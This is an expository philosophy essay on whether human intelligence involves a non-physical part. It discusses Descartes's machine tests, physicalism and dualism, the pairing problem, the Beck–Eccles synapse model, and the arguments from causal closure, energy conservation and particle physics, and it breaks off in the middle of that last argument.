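# Whether human intelligence has a non-physical part, and what the answer means for building general intelligence

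## What it means to call thinking non-physical

Whether human intelligence has a non-physical part is one form of the mind–body problem, the problem of how thoughts, feelings and experiences relate to the brain and the rest of the material world. The two best-known answers are physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical, and dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different. Some kind of dualism was the ordinary view for most of the history of Western philosophy. As late as 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a critic of dualism, called one version the "official doctrine", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003). Physicalism became dominant among philosophers around the 1960s. Dualists remain a substantial minority, and a few distinguished neuroscientists of the last century, including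 Wilder Penfield and John Eccles, also defended dualism.

If thinking depends on something outside physics, nobody can produce it merely by arranging matter, whether nerve tissue or silicon. René Descartes gave the classic statement of this argument in 1637, as a prediction about what machines would fail to do.

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, treated most of the living body as a machine. In Part V he compared the heartbeat to the motion of a clock, which follows from the arrangement of its weights and wheels, and he claimed that muscles, sleep, dreams and memory could be explained in the same way. He thought that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, nobody could tell that it differed in nature from a real one, but that two tests would expose a machine in human shape.

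Descartes used conversation as one test. He granted that a machine could utter words, even in response to touch, asking what you want if you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it if you touch it in another. But he thought it could never vary and combine its words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can.

Descartes's other test is whether a machine can cope with as wide a range of situations as a person can. A machine might perform many tasks as well as a person or better, as a clock keeps time better than we do, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it had been working from the layout of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes called reason "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He argued that people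 face more kinds of situation than any machine could have arrangements for, and that because they cope anyway, something other than the arrangement of their parts must be guiding them. He concluded that the reasoning soul could not arise from matter and that God must create it separately.

The older English translation has Descartes calling a talking, all-purpose machine "morally impossible", which now sounds like a point of ethics. A modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reproduces, has "for all practical purposes impossible". Descartes was therefore estimating how much variety a mechanism could hold, not claiming that such a machine was a contradiction. To support his estimate, he argued that the organs of speech cannot explain the difference between people and animals. Magpies and parrots have the organs to pronounce words but cannot show that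 they understand them, while people born deaf and mute, who lack the use of those organs, invent signs of their own.

The weak premise is that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action. A programmable computer, which Descartes knew nothing like, can carry out indefinitely many procedures with a single arrangement of parts, depending on the instructions in its memory. The number of its parts therefore doesn't set a limit on what it can do. A machine that passed both tests would not prove that human beings lack an immaterial soul, but it would remove this reason for believing in one. In 1950 Alan Turing also proposed a conversation test, which judged machines by whether their written conversation could pass for a person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that archival evidence suggests he knew of Descartes's version.

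### What counts as physical

Descartes defined matter as stuff that takes up space. Later materialists added that it was solid and moved by contact. Physics has since dropped that picture. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk points out that electrons, if they are particles at all, have no size and do not consist of any stuff. In *From Materialism to Physicalism*, he says he thinks this is why philosophers switched from the word "material" to "physical". Philosophers now usually define a physical property as the sort of property that physical theory describes, such as mass or electric charge.

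Defining "physical" as whatever physics describes leads to Hempel's dilemma, named after the German-American philosopher of science Carl Hempel. The definition could refer to today's physics or to the finished physics of the future, and both options cause problems. If it refers to today's physics, then physicalism, the claim that everything is physical, is almost certainly false, because today's physics will change. Eighteenth-century physics included caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat and does not exist. Ney (2020), in *The Fundamentality of Physics*, gives two examples of what is still missing: physicists do not know what makes up dark matter, which is about 85 per cent of the mass in the universe, and they have not agreed even on a starting point for a quantum theory of gravity. If the definition refers to a finished physics, nobody knows what physicalism means. That physics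 might even include minds among its basic ingredients, in which case a dualist could accept physicalism without changing any beliefs.

Some physicalists accept the first half of it. Melnyk argues that scientists endorse a hypothesis when it is more probable than its worked-out rivals, even if it is less than 50 per cent probable, and that physicalism based on current physics deserves the same treatment. Ney drops the demand that physics be complete. She proposes that physics has a special place because its explanations are broader, deeper and more precise than those of any other science, a standard that current physics already meets.

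The more common repair adds a restriction. In *On Characterizing the Physical*, Wilson (2005) counts something as physical if present or future physics gives an approximately accurate treatment of it and it is not fundamentally mental. Wilson thinks the real problem with relying on future physics is that it might posit conscious particles or basic mental forces, not that its content is unknown. Without the restriction, physicalism would survive such a discovery, which ought to refute it. The restriction excludes only what is fundamentally mental, so pain and reasoning can still be physical, provided they consist in the activity of parts that do not themselves feel or reason.

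Daniel Stoljar points out a known flaw in this repair in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001). He describes a possible world whose most basic properties are both mental and physical, and objects that a definition should not rule out such a world in advance. The flaw is serious for discussions of panpsychism, the view that consciousness in some form is a basic feature of matter. It matters much less for intelligence, where the dispute is not about whether basic particles can reason. Wilson's definition still gives a usable test for thinking. To call thinking non-physical is to hold that it involves something physics will never describe, or that some ingredient of it understands, judges or decides without being made of simpler ingredients that do none of these things.

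### The positions and their names

Physicalists do not expect to find elephants or courts of appeal in a physics textbook. They need a relation that ties such things to the physical, and the standard candidate is supervenience, which holds when there can be no difference of one kind without some difference of another. The American philosopher David Lewis illustrated it with a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but two pictures cannot differ in symmetry or clutter unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Applied to the whole world, the idea becomes a definition:

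> Physicalism is true of our world only if every possible world that duplicates it physically duplicates it in all respects.

If supervenience holds, two people who are alike atom for atom, with the same surroundings and history, cannot differ in what they are thinking. Supervenience does not require each kind of thought to be identical with one kind of brain state. The same thought could occur in creatures with quite different biology and perhaps in AI systems with none, as Stoljar allows in his 2025 article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The definition says "only if" because supervenience may not be enough for physicalism. A dualist could believe that mental properties are something extra but that physical properties necessitate them.

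Dualists disagree about what the non-physical part is. *Substance dualism* is Descartes's view that the mind is a distinct, non-physical thing. A substance in his sense can exist without anything else, and *The Mind-Body Problem* (Crane, 2025) contrasts this with a haircut, which cannot exist without the hair. A soul that goes on thinking after the body dies would be a substance. *Property dualism* is the more modest view that only physical things exist but some of them have non-physical properties. On this view, the brain of someone with toothache has a weight and a pattern of electrical activity, and the pain is a further property of the brain that physics leaves out.

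*Hylomorphism* comes from Aristotle and is harder to classify. Aristotle analysed every material thing into matter and the form that organises it. Socrates is flesh and bone with the form of a human being, and his soul is that form. A soul of this kind seems more like the way a body is organised than a separate thing, and as an account of seeing or digesting it doesn't conflict with physiology. But Aristotle made an exception for the intellect. He inferred that it has no bodily organ because it can take in anything, whereas an eye responds only to light. Thomas Aquinas built this exception into Christian philosophy in the thirteenth century, and his followers still defend it.

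Theories of a non-physical mind also differ on what it does. According to *interactionism*, mind and brain cause changes in each other. A stubbed toe produces pain in the mind, and the pain makes the hand reach for the foot. This matches everyday experience, but it faces an objection from causal closure, the principle that any physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. According to *epiphenomenalism*, the brain causes both the pain and the hand's movement, and the pain has no physical effects.

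Many people who dislike both dualism and blunt physicalism prefer to say that the mind "emerges" from the brain. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) distinguishes two meanings of the word. A phenomenon is *weakly emergent* when it follows from the rules that govern its parts and the starting conditions, but is surprising given those rules. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Patterns called gliders crawl across the grid although none of the rules is about gliders, and anyone with enough patience could calculate that they will. A phenomenon is *strongly emergent* when nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle, so that nature must contain extra basic laws to connect the two levels. Chalmers, a property dualist, believes that consciousness is the only clear case. Physicalism is compatible with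 weak emergence but not with strong emergence. Neuroscientists who say that intelligence emerges from neurons nearly always mean the weak kind.

### Four claims that people run together

Cognition means perceiving, remembering, reasoning, using language and deciding, defined by what these abilities let a creature do. Phenomenal consciousness means subjective experience, or what it is like to see red or to be in pain. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers uses the term "easy problems" for explaining how a system discriminates between stimuli, reports on its own states and controls its behaviour. He sees no deep difficulty in principle with the idea that a physical system could do all of this. But he denies that such an explanation would account for experience.

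The distinction between intelligence and experience matters because the most influential modern arguments against physicalism concern experience alone. One of them involves imagining a "zombie", an exact physical copy of a person with no inner experience. Even if the argument works and consciousness is something over and above the physical, it shows nothing about the source of intelligence, because the zombie's brain and body go through the same motions as the original's, so it still talks, calculates and plans in exactly the same way. Descartes contributed to the confusion by using "thought" for every conscious state, including sensations. This moved the case for an immaterial mind away from the intellect, where Aristotle's followers had rested it, yet his own two tests concern only performance.

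With that line drawn, four claims come apart.

| Claim | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Thinking is non-physical | Descartes; Aquinas and his followers, for the intellect; John Eccles among neuroscientists |
| Thinking is physical but not computable | The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose |
| Thinking is computable but needs a living body | The philosopher John Searle comes close |
| Only experience is non-physical | Chalmers; Frank Jackson in 1982, though he later returned to physicalism |

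Penrose holds that human understanding is physical but not computable, meaning that a digital computer could not work it out by a step-by-step procedure. His argument starts from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal mathematics. His position is easy to mistake for dualism, but he looks for the explanation in physical processes that science has yet to describe. If he is right, no digital computer will understand mathematics as people do, but a different kind of artefact that used the same physics might.

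Searle instead objects that a program simulating a brain would produce the right answers without understanding them, just as a computer model of a storm calculates rainfall without making anything wet. He thinks real understanding requires the causal powers of brain tissue. He fits the third row imperfectly, because he allowed that an artificial material with the same powers might also work. Other philosophers insist more strictly on a living body, but many of them reject the computational half of the claim. None of these views requires anything non-physical. Crane points out that theories on which thinking involves the whole body and its surroundings are compatible with both physicalism and its denial.

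The four claims also differ in what would count against them. A machine that reasoned as well as people across every subject would be strong evidence against Descartes's estimate of what mechanisms can do. If it ran on an ordinary digital computer, it would also count against Penrose's claim. Searle could reply that the machine was only simulating thought. Chalmers could keep his dualism, which does not rule out such a machine.

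## What a non-physical part of intelligence would have to do

Suppose a mathematician reads a conjecture, thinks about it for a month and writes down a new proof. If a non-physical part of her did some of the thinking, it must have received information from her brain, because she read the conjecture with her eyes. It must also have done some cognitive work that her neurons did not do, such as spotting the lemma that completes the argument, and changed what her hand wrote.

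Philosophers often call such a part a soul, usually meaning just a non-physical mind. To contribute to intelligence, a soul would have to receive information, do some work of its own, and affect the brain. If it received nothing, it would not know which problem to solve. If it did no work of its own, it would only return what the neurons had already worked out. If it changed nothing, it might understand a proof, but the brain would have to write the proof unaided. Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *The mind-brain relationship and the perspective of meaning*, counts both the input and the output as difficulties for dualism, although he also rejects physicalism.

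A pocket calculator does all three jobs for someone adding up a bill. It takes in keystrokes, does the sum and displays digits, which the person copies down. An observer who could follow everything in the person's head but could not see the calculator would see the person write correct digits that nothing in the head explained. A soul that contributed to intelligence should leave a similar gap in a complete record of the brain. Even if it left no mark there when it received information, it would have to leave one when it changed what the hand wrote.

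### Tracing the proof back from the hand

When a person writes, the pen moves because muscles in the hand and forearm shorten, and a muscle fibre shortens when a motor neuron releases a chemical onto it. If a non-physical part of intelligence acted directly on the muscle, electrodes would record a contraction with no nerve impulse before it. There is little reason to expect this, because a person whose motor nerves to the hand and forearm are severed cannot write with that hand, even if they intend to.

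The motor neurons for the hand lie in the spinal cord. Each one fires when signals from other neurons, including neurons in the motor cortex, push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold. A soul acting on these motor neurons would make them fire without enough incoming signal. But brain–machine interfaces suggest that the decision forms before signals reach the spinal cord. *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* (Georgiev, 2023) describes systems in which electrodes record activity in the cortex and a program turns it into commands for a robotic arm. After several months of practice, people can control the arm without moving a muscle. These systems bypass the spinal cord and the hand, so whatever formed the intention must already have affected the cortex.

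In the cortex, each neuron fires because of input from many others, and the chain of causes leads back to areas involved in planning, language and memory. Most of the input arrives through chemical synapses. When an impulse reaches the end of one neuron, it lets in calcium ions, which can make a vesicle, a small packet of transmitter, empty into the gap between the cells. The transmitter crosses the gap and opens ion channels in the next neuron. The release, called *exocytosis*, is a matter of chance, and many impulses don't trigger it.

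An observer can measure the chance that a synapse releases a vesicle. *A Practical Guide to Using CV Analysis for Determining the Locus* describes the smallest unit of transmission as the miniature voltage change that the contents of one vesicle produce in the receiving neuron. *Identifiability of a Binomial Synapse* sets out the standard model, which treats a synapse as *N* independent release sites, each with the same probability *p* of releasing a vesicle when an impulse arrives. A soul that acted at the synapse would change *p*.

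Suppose that one site has a *p* of 0.3 and that the observer records *n* = 2,100 impulses. The expected number of releases is *np*, or 630, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), or 21. If the mathematician's intention raised *p* to 0.33, the expected number would be 693, three standard deviations higher. Detecting a change in *p* one-tenth as large would take about a hundred times as many impulses. The observer would also need to rule out ordinary causes, because recent firing and calcium levels change *p* too. Under physicalism, the rest of the brain can affect the site only by changing the physical conditions there. If *p* changed with the intention while those conditions stayed the same, that would be evidence against physicalism.

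The last step back is to the ion channels, proteins that open and close with probabilities that depend on voltage or on the chemicals bound to them. A soul acting here would make a channel open more or less often than it would from its physical state alone. For the soul to contribute at this or any other step from the hand inwards, the preceding physical events must fail to determine what happens next, or fail to determine its probability. If they never fail, the soul has done nothing, because the causes of the proof run back through a month of brain activity to the light that entered the mathematician's eyes.

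### Adding a push, biasing chance or having no effect

The most direct way for a soul to act on the brain is to add force or energy. It might pull a channel protein open or push an ion through. This could take very little energy, since a single protein is tiny and the brain amplifies small signals, but any amount raises a question about the conservation of energy. Sensitive enough instruments would show charged particles accelerating more than the measured fields could explain.

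Alternatively, the soul might influence events that physics leaves to chance. Some dualists prefer this because it seems not to require the soul to exert a force. But to contribute to mathematics, the soul would have to favour patterns of neural activity that lead to a valid proof over the far more numerous patterns that lead to nonsense. It could do this by changing how often particular events happen, which would depart from the probabilities that quantum theory assigns. Or it could keep each event's frequency the same but coordinate events at many synapses, which would produce correlations with no physical cause. If the frequencies and correlations matched what physics predicts, a mathematician would find proofs exactly as often as her brain would unaided.

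Researchers have tested a related idea, that human intention can bias the output of a quantum random device. *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness* reports evidence against such an effect. This counts against the view that minds can influence chance events in general, but a dualist can consistently hold that a soul influences only its own brain.

The remaining option is epiphenomenalism, the view that the soul has no physical effects. Georgiev considers what follows if equations containing only physical quantities determine the future of the brain and its surroundings from their present state. Conscious experiences do not appear in these equations, so the predicted future is the same whether or not the brain produces them. The mathematician would write the same proof with or without conscious experiences. Even her report that the answer came to her in a flash would have a complete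 physical explanation, which Mukhopadhyay finds hard to accept.

Georgiev assumes that the physical equations are complete, so his argument cannot show that they are. He thinks the result refutes epiphenomenalism, because natural selection could not have favoured experiences that did nothing. Whether or not he is right, an epiphenomenal soul fails the third part of the specification, because although it may be conscious of the proof, it plays no part in explaining how anyone came to write the proof down.

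### Elisabeth's question

In May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul that is only a thinking substance could move the "spirits", the fluid that he believed worked the nerves and muscles. Janssen-Lauret, in *Elisabeth of Bohemia as a Naturalistic Dualist*, says she was the first of his correspondents to state the problem in detail. In Jonathan Bennett's modern English version of the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth*, she reasons that how a thing moves depends on how hard it is pushed, on the manner of the push, and on the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and having a shape requires taking up space. Descartes had denied that the soul takes up space, so it seemed unable to have a shape or push anything.

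Descartes replied that we have a basic notion of the union of soul and body, and that we go wrong when we try to understand it as one body pushing another. He compared it to the way many people thought of a rock's weight, as a real thing, distinct from the rock, that moved the rock downwards without pressing a surface against it. Descartes thought they were wrong about rocks, but they understood the idea easily, and he believed that we have it to understand how the soul moves the body.

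Elisabeth could not see why a false theory of weight should make it more credible that something immaterial moves a body, when the theory's failure might equally confirm that nothing immaterial does. She wrote that granting the soul "matter and extension" would be easier for her than believing that something immaterial could move a body. She also found it hard to understand why a soul that can exist without the body, and has learned to reason well, should lose that ability because of "some vaporous condition of the body". Descartes answered that we learn about the union of soul and body from ordinary life, not from philosophy. He added that the mind cannot clearly conceive of the two as distinct and united at the same time, since that would mean conceiving of them as both two things and one.

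Elisabeth's premise about contact no longer holds, since a magnet can move a nail without touching it. Dualists can also answer the demand for a mechanism. In *Problems with the “Problems” with Psychophysical Causation*, McKay points out that we explain how a thrown baseball breaks a window by listing the events in between. However long the list, each event must cause the next with nothing in between. Direct causation without a mechanism therefore occurs in physics too, and a decision might cause the first physical event in an action in the same way.

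McKay's reply refutes the claim that interaction is impossible, but it gives no law for how the interaction works. Physics has a law for how strongly the magnet pulls at each distance. A dualist theory of the proof would need a comparable law for which thoughts affect which neurons, and by how much.

### What ties this soul to this brain

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made Elisabeth's worry more precise in what philosophers call the *pairing problem*. He imagined two guns, A and B, that fire at the same moment and kill Adam and Bob. Kim's view is that gun A killed Adam and gun B killed Bob, and not the reverse, because each gun stood in the right position relative to its victim. Now suppose that two souls in exactly the same state each decide to raise a left arm, and the left arms of two identical bodies go up. If the souls have no location in space, position cannot determine which soul raised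 which arm.

Saying that each soul moves its own body does not explain why a soul acts on one body rather than another. Biola University's *Why does my soul act on my particular body* explains that this answer is circular, because for a dualist, what makes a body yours is that your soul acts on it. The University of Notre Dame's *Arguments against dualism* notes that Kim's reasoning applies equally to epiphenomenalism, which denies that the mind acts on the body but still needs to explain why a brain produces pain in one non-spatial mind and not another.

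Dualists have several replies to the question of what pairs a soul with one particular body. They can place souls in space, as Elisabeth had suggested. McKay holds that a basic relation may join each soul to its body, and that this relation needs no analysis because spatial relations can't ultimately be analyzed either. Kim had already said that the word "union" "merely gives a name to the mystery". Other dualists suggest that each brain produces a soul with properties that fit that brain alone, or that the pairing is a brute fact with no explanation. *Personal Ontology* (2024) argues that the same problem arises if people are physical objects made of parts, because their pairing with those parts is just as brute. Hyde (2023), in *Kim and the Pairing Problem for Dualism*, defends a view of the soul like Aquinas's. Treating the soul as the form of a particular body makes the pairing less puzzling,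 but the puzzle returns if the intellect has no bodily organ, since something must still connect its conclusions to one person's brain.

These replies suggest that Kim's original problem can be answered. In *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, Shiller argues that a harder version arises inside the brain, and calls it the neural discernment problem. A soul would have to affect the right neurons out of billions, and the right ones change from moment to moment. Neurons differ in size, shape and chemistry, but a neuron's function depends mostly on its connections. Apart from their connections, the neurons in the motor cortex that control the feet do not differ systematically from those that control the hands.

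Shiller's example is picking up a cup of tea. We do not consciously set the tension of each muscle, so a dualist can say the brain calculates it. But the brain must first represent the goal, and on the dualist's view the soul has to create that representation by exciting some neurons and not others. The representation must be detailed, because we can choose to extend a finger or spill a little tea, and Shiller thinks it would take more than a few dozen neurons. The representation of a new lemma would surely have to be at least as detailed.

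Each reply to Kim is harder to defend at this scale. If a soul acts on the neurons it overlaps, it must keep contorting itself to cover the right ones. The effect of a decision then depends on the soul's shape rather than on what the person decided, which brings back much of what people dislike about epiphenomenalism. If special unions or matching properties link the soul to neurons, there must be a vast number of them, and something must set them up while the brain is growing, before the connections that distinguish the neurons exist. If the links are brute facts, there is no reason why deciding to raise an arm should raise it instead of stamping a foot. God could arrange everything, as the philosopher Alvin Plantinga has suggested for Kim's version, but Shiller objects that God would then be working out the details of everything we do.

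A dualist could answer that the soul learns by trial and error, much as patients learn to control a robotic arm without knowing which of their neurons the electrodes record. Learning would explain how control improves, but not how the soul can affect one neuron without affecting its neighbour, which it must be able to do before it can learn from the results. Shiller argues that a theory loses plausibility with every difference in causal power that it leaves unexplained, and that interactionism leaves an enormous number unexplained. He does not claim to have proved interactionism impossible.

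### The Beck and Eccles proposal

John Eccles, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for work on how nerve cells signal, proposed in *Do Mental Events Cause Neural Events Analogously to the Probability Fields* that the soul acts on the vesicles in the endings of cortical neurons. About 50 vesicles sit in a regular grid at each ending, and whether a vesicle releases its transmitter is a matter of chance. In *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex*, he compared the mind's influence to a quantum probability field, which has "neither mass nor energy" but can still affect what happens at tiny sites.

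Eccles also divided the mind into units he called *psychons* and assigned each one to its own bundle of cortical tissue, which he called a *dendron*. This gives the pairing problem an answer of sorts, but it does not explain what ties a psychon to its dendron.

The physics came from Friedrich Beck, with whom Eccles published a model in 1992. They proposed that an arriving impulse puts part of the release machinery into an unstable state, separated from release by an energy barrier. A particle-like disturbance may then tunnel through the barrier, as quantum objects can, and trigger the release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* reports their estimate that, over a few nanometres, quantum effects would outweigh heat if the tunnelling object had an effective mass below about ten times that of an electron. A calcium ion is roughly 73,000 times as heavy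 as an electron, which helps to explain why later versions of the model involve electrons moving between molecules. The model yields release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, in line with what experimenters observe.

The soul enters Beck and Eccles's account only through a further assumption, that an intention works "by momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis in selected cortical areas" (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beck and Eccles gave no further justification for this assumption. The agreement with measured probabilities of exocytosis therefore supports, at most, the tunnelling mechanism, which a physicalist could accept.

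Another difficulty is that thoughts correspond to the coordinated activity of thousands of neurons, and independent chance events at single synapses would most likely add up to noise. Beck later suggested ways order might arise, but the problem remains unsolved. Smith, in *Synapses, quantum theory and panpsychism*, concluded from the molecular biology of synapses that quantum effects on their operation are unlikely. *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014) found that the indeterminacy described by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is too small to affect synapses, that chaos would not amplify it enough, and that random thermal motion would outweigh it. The paper allowed that other kinds of quantum indeterminacy can be much larger, but nobody had shown that they play a role in the brain.

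*The Eccles-Beck Approach*, which Closer To Truth attributes to the physicist Henry Stapp, accepts that quantum uncertainty matters at synapses and that mental effort affects the brain. But it rejects the further assumption that the mind changes the basic quantum probabilities, a change that would in principle allow messages to travel backwards in time.

A few researchers have continued the work on synapses. In *The quantum physics of synaptic communication via the SNARE protein complex*, Glazebrook and Georgiev (2018) returned to the model 25 years later and focused on the proteins that help vesicles fuse with the cell membrane. Georgiev now identifies the conscious mind with the quantum state of the brain, which makes the mind physical. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that linked nuclear spins in calcium phosphate molecules could coordinate release across several neurons. This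 mechanism also requires no soul. It would address the problem of independent synapses, and researchers could test it by swapping in different isotopes of lithium.

The Beck and Eccles model addresses only the last of the three jobs. It proposes a place where a soul might change what the hand writes, but it does not explain how the soul learns what the problem is or how it finds a proof that the neurons could not find.

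### What each version predicts

Physicalism predicts none of the following effects. Only epiphenomenalism, the last entry, adds nothing that an observer could measure.

- If the soul adds force or energy, ions or proteins in the brain will sometimes move in ways that the measured physical forces do not account for, and the discrepancy will come and go with the person's thinking.
- If the soul biases chance, events such as vesicle release will become more or less frequent with the person's intentions while local physical conditions stay the same. Alternatively, each frequency will stay normal, but events at separate synapses will be correlated without any physical signal or shared physical cause.
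- If Beck and Eccles are right, the probability of release will rise in selected cortical areas when a person intends to act, by more than the physical state of the synapses can explain. Finding a quantum trigger for release would not be enough.
- If the soul does cognitive work by any of these means, an exact physical copy of the mathematician's brain without the soul will perform worse than the original. It will miss the proof, or find it less often.
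- If epiphenomenalism is true, no measurement of brain or behaviour will differ from what physicalism predicts, and the copy will write the same proof.

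## Whether known physics leaves room for it

A soul that contributed to intelligence would have to change something physical in the brain, either by exerting a force or by changing the probability of an event. The main philosophical argument against such a soul is that physical causes already account for everything physical that happens in the brain, which leaves the soul nothing to do. *The Rise of Physicalism*, by the philosopher David Papineau (2001), is one of the most thorough defences of this argument. The physicist Sean Carroll has since argued for a similar conclusion from particle physics.

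### The causal argument

Tiehen, in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, takes the argument from Papineau. In a slightly different order, its premises are:

- Mental events have physical effects.
- Every physical event has a complete physical cause, meaning one that is enough to bring the event about or, where chance is involved, to fix its probability. This is causal closure.
- The physical effects of mental events do not all have two independent causes.

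The conclusion is that mental events are physical events or, in the weaker version that many physicalists prefer, that they consist in physical events.

Suppose a mathematician's insight makes her write down a lemma. If causal closure is true, the movement of her hand has a complete physical cause in her nerves and brain. If the insight were something separate, the movement would have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, compares this to two bullets striking a victim at the same moment. Such a coincidence can happen occasionally, but it is hard to believe that one happens every time someone acts on a thought. The insight must therefore be part of the physical cause.

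A dualist can escape the conclusion only by rejecting a premise. Epiphenomenalists deny that mental events have physical effects, but this would mean that the non-physical part of the mind doesn't help anyone write a proof. Few people on either side think that our actions routinely have two independent causes. Gibb, a dualist, accepts that the plausibility of dualism therefore depends on whether causal closure is false.

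### How causal closure won support

Causal closure became a common view only in the twentieth century. Papineau recounts its history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Naturalism* (2007) to answer the charge that physicalists simply decided to believe it.

In the early seventeenth century, the "mechanical philosophers" held that matter changes its motion only when other matter hits it. Leibniz saw that this left no way for a mind to move a body. He kept his dualism by proposing that God had set minds and bodies running in step, like two clocks that agree without affecting each other. Newton's physics removed the difficulty, because it allowed forces that act without contact and set no limit on how many kinds there were. Early Newtonians added mental and vital forces to gravity and magnetism without contradicting Newton's laws.

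The conservation of energy, which physicists accepted in the middle of the nineteenth century, made such forces harder to defend. Hermann von Helmholtz, who first stated the principle mathematically in full generality, objected that a special life force would make perpetual motion possible. If the force could switch off a body's gravity for a moment, someone could raise the body without doing any work, let the gravity return and extract work from the fall. But the principle ruled out only mental forces that arose spontaneously. It allowed a mental force that obeyed strict laws, storing energy and giving it back. Many people at the time believed in such a force, and the phrase "nervous energy" survives from their theories.

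Papineau thinks later evidence also ruled out law-governed mental forces. According to Gibb's reconstruction, he relies on two inductive arguments. The first is that forces that once seemed special have turned out to be combinations of a few basic physical forces, so a mental force probably would too. The second is that if mental forces acted in the body, detailed physiological research, especially on nerve cells, should have found some sign of them, but it has found only forces that also operate outside living things. Papineau concludes that causal closure "has been fully established by over a century of empirical research".

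Calling closure "fully established" overstates the evidence. The argument rests on an absence of evidence for non-physical causes, so it is only as good as the search for them. Physiologists did much of the classic work on nerve impulses in isolated tissue, such as the giant nerve fibre of the squid, where no dualist expects to find a human soul. The research does show that the mechanism behind nerve impulses works without a soul, and human neurons use the same kind of mechanism. That makes closure probable in the human brain, but it is still an extrapolation.

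### Does a soul break the conservation of energy?

Many philosophers think the conservation of energy refutes interactionism more directly. If a soul moved matter, they say, energy would appear from nowhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this argument famous in 1991. Mario Bunge went further and warned that physics, chemistry, biology and economics would collapse if dualism were true.

Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, begin by stating the objection properly. A brain takes in sugar and gives off heat, so its energy is never constant. What physicists mean by conservation is that the energy in any region changes only by flowing across the region's boundary. The number of people in a room obeys a similar rule, provided that nobody is born or dies there, because it changes only when someone goes through a door. For energy,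 physicists write the rule as

> ∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

where ρ is the energy per unit volume at a point and J describes how energy flows. The equation means that energy can build up at a point only if it flows in from the surroundings.

In 1918, the German mathematician Emmy Noether published a theorem that explains why energy is conserved. She proved that each continuous symmetry in the laws of a physical system has a corresponding conserved quantity. If the laws are the same at all times, energy is conserved, and if they are the same in all places, momentum is conserved.

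If the law of gravity changed over time, energy would not be conserved. Lifting one kilogram by one metre normally takes 9.8 joules, and the weight releases 9.8 joules when it falls. If gravity were half as strong during the lift and then returned to normal, the lift would take 4.9 joules and the fall would still release 9.8. The change in the law alone would produce a gain of 4.9 joules, which is how Helmholtz's perpetual motion machine would work.

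Noether also proved the converse, that if a quantity is conserved, the corresponding symmetry holds. A soul would break the symmetries, because it would act only in one brain during one lifetime. Cucu and Pitts conclude that energy and momentum would not be conserved where and when a soul acted on a brain.

Many dualists have tried to avoid this result. The British philosopher E. J. Lowe once suggested that the mind might alter a physical constant, such as the charge on the electron, without creating any energy. Cucu and Pitts tested the idea on a simple field φ in one dimension, with a "constant" *k* that the mind can vary. The conservation equation then becomes

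> ∂ρ/∂t + ∂J/∂x = ½φ² ∂k/∂t

The right-hand side is zero when *k* stays constant. When the mind changes *k*, energy appears or disappears at that point. Other dualists have proposed that the mind takes energy from one place and puts the same amount in another, but energy conservation applies at every point separately, so this would violate it in both places.

Cucu and Pitts think that dualists should accept that minds violate conservation of energy. Assuming that energy is conserved in the brain means assuming that the same laws hold there as everywhere else, which interactionists deny. *Conservation of Energy* (Pitts 2020) argues that measurements on steam engines and refrigerators don't settle the matter, because nobody ever thought that souls act on those machines. If energy were not quite conserved in brains, it would still be conserved in refrigerators and stars. Pitts adds that Newton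 and Leonhard Euler, the leading physicists of their times, both believed that minds move bodies, and neither seems to have worried that this would violate a conservation law.

This reply defeats the claim that physics has already proved interactionism false, but it does less to show that interactionism is likely. Cucu and Pitts admit that it would be unreasonable to claim, without a reason, that energy is conserved everywhere except on Venus. They think the brain is different because dualists have independent arguments for expecting an exception there, so the reply is only as strong as those arguments. Pitts has also found that general relativity makes it harder for a soul to act on a body. In the simplest model, the soul's influence would have to be the same at every place and time, so a human soul's influence would have to be zero. The difficulty may shrink in more complicated models.

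Neither author claims that energy really does appear in brains. Their conclusion is that researchers have to settle the matter by studying brains.

### Carroll's argument from the Core Theory

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues that physicists already know the laws that govern the particles in a brain, and that these laws leave no gaps. He starts from the Core Theory rather than from energy conservation. The Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It is a quantum field theory, in which the basic things are fields that fill space and particles are small packets of energy in those fields.

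The Core Theory omits dark matter and does not apply near a black hole. But physicists can tell in advance where theories of this type should work, which is an unusual advantage. Newton could not know when his law of gravity would fail, whereas a quantum field theory of this kind should hold as long as gravity is weak and the energy that particles exchange stays below a certain cutoff.

Experiments at particle accelerators have confirmed the Core Theory up to energies of about 10¹¹ electron volts per particle collision. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electron volts, and no chemical or electrical reaction in a living body involves more than about 10². The theory could therefore fail in the brain because of the energies involved only if physicists were wrong about its range by a factor of about a billion.

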